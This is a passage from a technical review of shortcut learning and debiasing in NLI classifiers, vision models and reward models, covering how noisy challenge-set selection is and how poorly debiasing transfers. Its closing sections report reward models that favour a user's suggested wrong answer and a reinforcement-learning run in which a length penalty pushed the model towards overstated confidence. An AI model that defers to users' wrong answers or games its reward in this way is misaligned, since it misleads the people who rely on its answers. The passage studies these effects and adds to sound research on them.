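| Follicles | Maturity of ovarian follicles | Size of the follicle |

Every dataset except Follicles had two versions, each with 800 training and 200 validation images. In one version, 98% of each class followed the shortcut. In the other, 98% of one class followed it and the other class was evenly split. Each group of exceptions had eight training images and two validation images. Follicles kept its natural proportions, with 1,507 images in all. The test sets were much larger, with 400 to 4,850 images per group for Squares, CelebA Smiling and Camelyon17.

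Delzer and Bender selected most models by the cell average described earlier, which is the average accuracy over the four combinations of class and shortcut value. One answer changes this score by 12.5 points in a group of two images, but by about 0.26 points in a group of 98. Even before any correction, the classifier for one version of Camelyon17 scored 75.0% on validation and 55.3% on the test.

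A model that gets only 30% of the exceptions right has a 9% chance of getting both validation images right. If a developer tries five such models and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets both right is 38%. The chance rises to 85% with 20 models and to almost 100% with 100 models.

#### How well validation scores predicted test scores

The validation score was still useful on Squares, where the features are simple. The method P-ClArC removes the shortcut's direction from the network's internal representation at a layer the developer must choose. On both versions of Squares, the layer with the best validation score also had the best test score. On one version of CelebA Blond, layer 1 had the best validation score, but layer 6 had the best test score.

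RR-ClArC, which instead penalises the network for being sensitive to that direction, has more settings to tune. Delzer and Bender took the 20 RR-ClArC models with the highest validation scores and compared those scores with their test scores. On Squares, the two followed the same general trend, although the validation scores overestimated test performance. On Follicles, they were only weakly related, but the model with the best validation score also had the best test score.

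They repeated the experiments with group labels from SpRAy, a tool that clusters images by the evidence the classifier relied on. These labels contained errors, which made the validation score almost useless on Follicles. The selected model scored 68.8% on the test set, worse than the uncorrected classifier's 72.5%. On CelebA Smiling, the selected model scored 57.0%. Training with the noisy labels had also produced a model about as good as the one chosen with true labels, which scored 68.7%, but it ranked twelfth in validation.

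#### Small and large searches

Two simpler methods had fewer settings to tune with the same validation score. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, on equal numbers of images from each group. For group DRO, Delzer and Bender tuned only the strength of the weight penalty, trying five values. The table gives average test scores over the five dataset versions on which they tried both kinds of group label. Uncorrected classifiers averaged 63.7%.

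| Method | Settings tuned | True labels | SpRAy labels | Largest change on one dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFR | None | 69.6 | 65.7 | 6.6 |
| Group DRO | Weight penalty | 71.0 | 70.2 | 5.7 |
| P-ClArC | Layer and how to compute the direction | 77.6 | 74.3 | 9.0 |
| RR-ClArC | The same, plus the penalty's strength and form | 79.1 | 75.8 | 11.7 |

The methods with small searches were steadier but did not score higher on average. Delzer and Bender attribute the steadiness to the short list of settings, which is less likely to include a model that fits the few exceptions by coincidence. Label errors alone don't explain the swings. On one version of Squares, where SpRAy's labels were nearly perfect, P-ClArC still fell from 85.2% to 76.2%.

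The explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not test it on its own, because the methods differ in much more than the number of settings. Delzer and Bender also checked DFR and Group DRO after every epoch and kept the best version, and Group DRO ran for several hundred epochs. The search therefore covered more than five candidates, although neighbouring epochs produce similar models and so count for less than separate candidates. A cleaner test would rerun the selection for RR-ClArC using random subsets of its own settings.

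The most accurate method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, averaged 85.0% on the same five dataset versions without selecting on group accuracy. It edits images until the classifier's prediction changes, then uses a teacher model to check whether the true class has changed. If it hasn't, the method adds the edited image to the training data under its original label. Delzer and Bender chose the stopping point by how often the teacher agreed with the classifier. The teacher was trained on balanced data, which gave this method information that the others lacked.

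### Reducing the noise

#### Separate examples for selection and reporting

A developer can choose the bias model on half of the challenge subset and report accuracy on the other half. The reported score is then free of what Cawley and Talbot call selection bias. Splitting the subset doesn't improve the choice itself, which is now based on fewer examples. With 63 examples instead of 126, the standard error at 95% accuracy rises from 1.9 to 2.7 points.

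Repeating the division at random makes better use of the data. Each time, the developer picks the winner on one half and records its accuracy on the other. Averaging these accuracies estimates how well the selection procedure works, and counting how often each model wins shows whether the choice is stable. This needs no extra training if the developer has saved every model's answers. But all the divisions reuse the same examples and training runs, so more repetitions cannot correct for an unrepresentative subset or a lucky seed.

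#### More runs

Training each candidate more times directly reduces the noise from random seeds, but it takes more compute. On the evidence-only subset, a one-point lead would equal two standard errors after about 15 runs per candidate. For six candidates that means 90 main models, as many as Zhao and colleagues needed for all five shortcuts. Retraining only the top two with new seeds takes less compute. The developer should then compare only the new runs, because luck in the old ones helped those two candidates reach the top.

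Extra runs cannot make up for a shortage of examples. Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting how much of the variance comes from correlation between examples and how much from independent errors. This can help a developer decide whether to collect more runs or more examples, since averaging over runs reduces both parts, while adding similar examples reduces only the independent part.

#### Fewer candidates

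Cutting the list of candidates has a limited effect because the expected excess grows slowly with K. Going from 100 candidates to 20 reduces it from 2.5σ to 1.9σ, and going from six to three reduces it from 1.27σ to 0.85σ. Dropping candidates also risks dropping the best one. If the list has to be short, widely spaced sizes are better than similar ones, which a small subset can't distinguish.

#### A rule for ties

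Another option is to treat all candidates within two standard errors of the winner as tied, and to choose the smallest. Applied to Zhao and colleagues' results, this rule changes two choices. The simple model replaces BERT-tiny for the evidence-only shortcut, and BERT-tiny replaces BERT-mini for subsequences. The choices for claim only (BERT-base), word overlap (BERT-tiny) and negation (the simple model) stay the same, so the rule selects three different bias models instead of four.

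The rule stops a developer from choosing a larger model because of a few answers, but the smallest bias model is not always the safest. On word overlap, breaking the tie by ordinary accuracy, which varies less, would favour BERT-mini (80.7%) over BERT-tiny (80.0%).

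## Whether the chosen model does better on data with other shortcuts

Developers who select by challenge accuracy assume that a main model that handles the exceptions to one shortcut in the development data will also do well on other data where shortcuts fail. How plausible this is depends on the other data. Suppose a developer selects a model using MNLI pairs in which full word overlap wrongly suggests entailment. New data may contain more such pairs from different genres, pairs in which low overlap wrongly suggests non-entailment, or pairs in which an unrelated cue such as negation is misleading.

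### The same shortcut in new data

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained BERT on SNLI with a hypothesis-only bias model and tested it on 12 other sets of sentence pairs. Debiasing did not improve accuracy on the two sets from MNLI, which the researchers expected because MNLI's hypotheses contain much the same cues as SNLI's. On the other 10, accuracy rose by an average of 1.1 points with product of experts and 1.25 points with debiased focal loss.

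These gains required labelled data from each target. The SNLI cues are stronger in some datasets than in others, so the researchers used each dataset's development set to choose the strength of debiasing from seven values. Ordinary training has no such setting. Liu and colleagues used methods with a fixed strength to train six debiased versions of BERT on MNLI. All six averaged 0.1 to 1.4 points lower than ordinary training on four general inference datasets. The two experiments used different training data, so their results aren't directly comparable, but a developer without labelled target data couldn't tune the strength for each target either.

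### Low overlap, the other end of the same shortcut

HANS tests only full overlap. Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, examined the whole range. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI and sorted SNLI examples by the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise. These are some of the accuracies:

| Overlap | BERT, entailment | BERT, non-entailment | RoBERTa, entailment | RoBERTa, non-entailment |
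|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 99.7 | 13.3 | 99.7 | 17.6 |
| 80% to just under 100% | 92.9 | 83.0 | 95.9 | 92.7 |
| 40% to just under 60% | 74.2 | 91.9 | 85.8 | 90.2 |
| Above 0% and under 20% | 55.5 | 96.7 | 68.6 | 96.0 |
| None | 61.6 | 95.2 | 77.2 | 93.6 |

The strong preference for entailment almost disappears as soon as one word differs. At low overlap, both models lean towards non-entailment instead, and BERT misses nearly half of the entailments.

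Rajaee and colleagues tried three debiasing methods: training for 20 epochs, retraining on examples that a bag-of-words model forgets, and product of experts with TinyBERT as the bias model. These raised BERT's accuracy on the non-entailed half of HANS from 29.3% to 32.6%, 55.9% and 62.2% respectively. On low-overlap pairs, however, the debiased models performed about as well as the ordinary one.

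Some of the gap at low overlap probably reflects difficulty rather than a shortcut. Recognizing that "A couple sits in the grass" entails "People are outside" requires knowing that grass is usually outdoors. Many low-overlap non-entailment pairs describe unrelated scenes, so they are easy to reject. Still, a developer who selected on HANS-like examples would not have found a model that does better here.

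In one result that supports transfer, product of experts raised BERT's accuracy from 56.9% to 71.6% on WANLI, a set of inference examples that GPT-3 generated and people then checked. The other two methods gained only one or two points. WANLI was not built around a single shortcut, so it is hard to say which change in the model produced the gain.

Examples with low overlap can also provide a useful second challenge subset. The exceptions to a rule that predicts non-entailment when overlap is below 20% are all entailments, while the exceptions to the full-overlap rule include no entailments. A main model that improves on the full-overlap subset just by answering "entailment" less often will therefore lose accuracy on the low-overlap subset.

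### A different shortcut

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also debiased BERT against one MNLI shortcut and tested it on another. One bias model used only the hypothesis, and its challenge data was the hard part of MNLI's mismatched development set. The other used syntactic cues, mainly word overlap, and measures of similarity between the two sentences. Its challenge data was HANS. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracies, and "smaller gain" is the lesser of the two improvements over ordinary training.

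| Debiased against | Method | MNLI hard | HANS | Average | Smaller gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Ordinary training | 77.55 | 61.88 | 69.7 | 0 |
| Hypothesis-only cues | Product of experts | **79.23** | 60.43 | 69.8 | −1.45 |
| Hypothesis-only cues | Debiased focal loss | 78.92 | 60.63 | 69.8 | −1.25 |
| Syntactic cues | Product of experts | 77.90 | 66.31 | 72.1 | 0.35 |
| Syntactic cues | Debiased focal loss | 77.66 | **69.26** | 73.5 | 0.11 |
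| Both | Product of experts | 78.61 | 68.04 | 73.3 | **1.06** |
| Both | Debiased focal loss | 78.36 | 69.10 | **73.7** | 0.81 |

Each kind of debiasing helped mainly against its own shortcut. Debiasing against hypothesis-only cues lowered HANS accuracy by about 1.5 points, but ordinary training varies by 1.9 points between runs, so this is no evidence of harm. Debiasing against the shortcut that HANS tests raised accuracy on the test for hypothesis-only cues by 0.35 points, which is also close to the variation between runs. Debiasing against both shortcuts kept most of the improvement on each.

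A developer who looked only at MNLI hard would choose the model with the lowest HANS accuracy of the seven. The correlation between the two accuracies across the models is −0.43. Seven models are too few to establish a real conflict, but there is no sign of the positive correlation required for selecting models this way.

Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern with different bias models. Ordinary training gave 63.8% accuracy on HANS, and debiasing against hypothesis-only cues gave 63.8% or 65.7%, depending on the method. Debiasing against word overlap raised HANS accuracy but lowered accuracy on SNLI's hard test set from 72.2% to 70.9% or 71.4%. Debiasing against sentence length lowered HANS accuracy to 56.9% or 59.5%, a larger drop than Zhao and colleagues saw after debiasing for negation.

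### Choosing one model with several challenge subsets

If accuracy on one shortcut is a poor predictor of accuracy on another, a developer needs a challenge subset for each shortcut that matters and a way to combine the scores. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' results can illustrate the options if we treat HANS as a second development subset.

Averaging the two accuracies selects joint debiasing with focal loss. But HANS accuracy ranges over nine points and MNLI hard accuracy over less than two, so HANS largely determines the average. Selecting by the lower of the two accuracies is worse because every model scores lower on HANS than on MNLI hard, so MNLI hard has no effect on the choice. This method selects the focal-loss model that was debiased only against syntactic cues.

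Comparing gains over ordinary training avoids part of this problem. The smaller of a model's two gains is highest for joint debiasing with product of experts and almost zero for the model selected using the minimum. Gains can still differ in scale, so a developer could divide each one by its standard error before comparing them. None of these rules reliably separates the best three or four models, because their HANS scores differ by about as much as scores from repeated runs.

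Any rule based on the lowest score also becomes noisier with more subsets. If a model is equally accurate on five subsets and each measurement has an independent error of standard deviation σ, the lowest score will on average be 1.16σ below the true accuracy.

Another possibility is to choose the best bias model for each shortcut and fuse the winners. Liu and colleagues compared three ways of doing this for word overlap, hypothesis-only cues and sentence length:

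| Method | HANS | SNLI hard | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.8 | 72.2 | 83.5 |
| Multiply the three example weights | 54.6 | 71.9 | 84.0 |
| Multiply the three bias models' predictions | 61.5 | 71.3 | 81.2 |
| Train three debiased models and ensemble them | 72.5 | 72.6 | 84.5 |

On HANS, both ways of merging the bias models during training did worse than no debiasing. Multiplying the weights nearly discards any example that a single bias model solves. If the three models assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 to the true label, the weight is 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.049. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' joint focal loss averages the probabilities first, so the same example has an average of 0.5 and a weight of 0.25 when γ is 2.

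Multiplying the predictions of bias models can count the same evidence more than once. Zhao and colleagues also do this when they add logits. A hypothesis-only model can pick up the hypothesis's length, so it overlaps with a model of sentence length. If both models give three labels probabilities of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) because of the same cue, their normalized product gives the first label a probability of 0.97. The combined bias model is then overconfident even if each model is calibrated.

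Joint training can still work, as it did for Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues with two shortcuts. Liu and colleagues' length model also lowered HANS accuracy when they used it alone, so it may have caused much of the damage. Their ensemble did best, but it requires running three models at test time. Ensembling often improves accuracy by itself, so a fair comparison would include an ensemble of three ordinarily trained models.

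### What stays in the model

The main model can become more accurate on challenge examples and still encode the shortcut. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) froze BERT models after training. They then trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict from the models' internal representations whether an example had a shortcut feature, such as a negation word or full word overlap. They measured how many times fewer bits it takes to transmit the correct answers when the representation is available. A score of 1 means the representation doesn't help, and a higher score means the feature is easier to extract.

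For word overlap in MNLI, ordinary BERT scored 3.2 on this measure and got 38.9% of the relevant non-entailed HANS examples right. Trained with debiased focal loss and TinyBERT as the bias model, it scored 4.8 and got 75.3% right. The shortcut was therefore easier to read from the more accurate model's representation. Robustness and extractability were positively correlated in six of seven combinations of dataset and shortcut, with coefficients from 0.29 to 0.76. The exception was negation in MNLI, at −0.26.

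Each correlation is based on only six to eight models, and none is significant in a two-sided test at the 5% level. A second experiment gives firmer support. When Mendelson and Belinkov strengthened the debiasing by raising γ in the focal loss from 1 to 4, overlap became easier to extract.

A probe can find the shortcut in a debiased model even if the model doesn't use it, because the probe is a separate classifier and the model's own output layer may ignore that information. A good model may even need to detect when two sentences share their words, since it could then check more closely who did what to whom. Product of experts may also preserve the information, because the main model learns to compensate for the bias model's prediction and may have to represent the shortcut to do so. Mendelson and Belinkov also found models whose predictions on hard examples had not improved even though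 the shortcut had become easier to extract. To find out whether a model uses a feature, researchers have to change the feature, or remove it from the representation, and see whether the predictions change.

### Single words and combinations of words

A model can also rely on a shortcut that has been removed from its training data. In *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) divided test examples by whether they had the usual label for a word they contain. In SNLI's training data, for example, 2,368 examples with "nobody" are contradictions and 13 are not, so the usual label for "nobody" is contradiction. They made this split for each of the 50 words most strongly linked to each label, then tested whether models were more accurate on examples with the usual label than on the rest.

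To weaken these links, they weighted the training examples so that, after weighting, every frequent word would appear about equally often with each label. On SNLI this involved 3,866 words. The weighting reduced the average imbalance on SNLI, QQP and QNLI (a dataset about whether a sentence answers a question), but not on MNLI, where the imbalance was already small.

RoBERTa models trained on the reweighted SNLI and QQP data were still more accurate on usual labels. For SNLI, the largest p-value from three runs rose from about 2 × 10⁻²³ to 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, so the evidence of a difference was weaker but still very strong. For QNLI, the evidence was mixed at the start and then disappeared. Networks trained from scratch on the reweighted data showed the same difference on all three datasets, so pretraining cannot be the only cause.

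One likely cause is pairs of adjacent words. Serrano and colleagues checked 200 random pairs in each dataset and found that reweighting had strengthened their links to labels. The average imbalance in SNLI rose from 0.059 to 0.122. A model that no longer learns to predict the label from "nobody" can still learn to predict it from "nobody is". However, unusual labels are wrong more often, as in any challenge subset, so some difference would remain even in a model that ignored individual words.

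*MiMu* (2025) reports that vision transformers rely more on image backgrounds than on added watermarks, and that performance with both shortcuts present falls between the results for each alone. The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024) cites earlier evidence that suppressing one shortcut increases dependence on others. A challenge subset for the suppressed shortcut cannot reveal this increased dependence.

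### Larger language models

Large language models might transfer better because they learn from much more varied data than BERT. Chua, Rees and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5 in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024). They trained it to give the same reasoning whether or not the user suggested an answer, then tried eight other misleading cues. For each cue, they measured how much more often the model gave a wrong answer with the cue than without it.

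The effect of suggested answers fell by 86% on new tasks. The effect of the other cues fell by 37% on average, compared with 12% for a control that used similar training without any cues. The reduction varied widely between cues. It was 71% for a wrongly labelled example in the prompt, 11% for a flawed argument, and 5% for the order of the options, which was no better than the control. When training used only one wording of the user's suggestion, the average reduction was 20% instead of 37%.

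Stronger evidence of transfer comes from Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*. They collected 124 shortcuts from questions about images that GPT-4o answered wrongly, such as assuming that someone with an umbrella is standing in the rain. They generated ten more images for each shortcut, fine-tuned models on some shortcuts and tested them on others. These are the accuracies before and after fine-tuning on the generated images:

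| Model | Unseen shortcuts, before | Unseen shortcuts, after | Ordinary questions, before | Ordinary questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.2 | 78.4 | 81.2 | 67.2 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 41.6 | 80.0 | 73.4 | 56.8 |

The gains on unseen shortcuts are far larger than any in the BERT experiments, though each test used only about 25 real questions. The losses on ordinary questions suggest that the gains may come from learning to avoid obvious answers, since the answer that looked obvious was wrong in every training example. The same weakness let simple tricks succeed on VQA-CP. Mixing ordinary questions into the training data reduced the losses to between 7 and 9 points, and accuracy on unseen shortcuts was still 64.8% for Qwen and 71.2% for Llama. Without any training, a prompt warning Qwen about misleading features raised its accuracy on the real shortcut questions from 37.9%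 to 51.6% and did not hurt its accuracy on ordinary questions.

### Reward models

Reward models provide the clearest recent cases of debiasing that fails to transfer. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics questions with short and long versions of the same correct answer. An older model favoured long answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove that preference, penalised length so much that they more often ranked a concise wrong answer above a long correct one. All five models also penalised expressions of uncertainty. When a user suggested a wrong answer, they preferred it in 24% to 63% of cases, even on questions they could otherwise answer correctly.

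Fein and colleagues then removed the direction associated with length from the models' internal representations. This narrowed the gap between short and long answers, which shows that the models had been using information about length, and a probe alone cannot show that. The same approach worked for uncertainty but not for agreement with the user, where reducing harmful agreement also reduced useful agreement or had other drawbacks.

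Optimising a language model against a reward model can turn such leftover biases into new behaviour. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model by reinforcement learning with a penalty for long answers. At the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Its multiple-choice accuracy and its tendency to give in to users did not change.

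Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the pressure moved from length to confidence. The length penalty clearly caused the change, because training without it didn't change confidence or accuracy. But the penalty also directly discourages hedging and explanation, so the experiment doesn't fully separate a shift to another bias from the usual drawbacks of short answers.

They also prove that scores on a fixed evaluation set cannot rule out such a shift. The proof keeps the evaluation data, reward model and debiasing step the same, and varies only the language model at the start of reinforcement learning. The evaluation scores are then identical, but training can improve quality without adding a bias, improve quality and add a new bias, add a new bias without improving quality, or only reduce quality. This holds even when the true quality of every answer in the evaluation set is known. Developers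 have to examine answers from the trained language model and track other features as well as the one they targeted. None of the 30 debiasing studies that Lamparth and colleagues reviewed reported enough of this evidence.

The proof does not apply directly to choosing a bias model for a classifier, because a classifier doesn't generate the examples it will be tested on. The lesson from the BERT experiments, that every shortcut needs its own test, still applies to reward models. It needs qualifying for large language models, because training on varied cues can improve their performance on cues they have not seen. The experiments showing this changed the training data and did not select among candidates by challenge accuracy. Testing selection would mean choosing language models by their accuracy on the exceptions to one shortcut and measuring them on several others.
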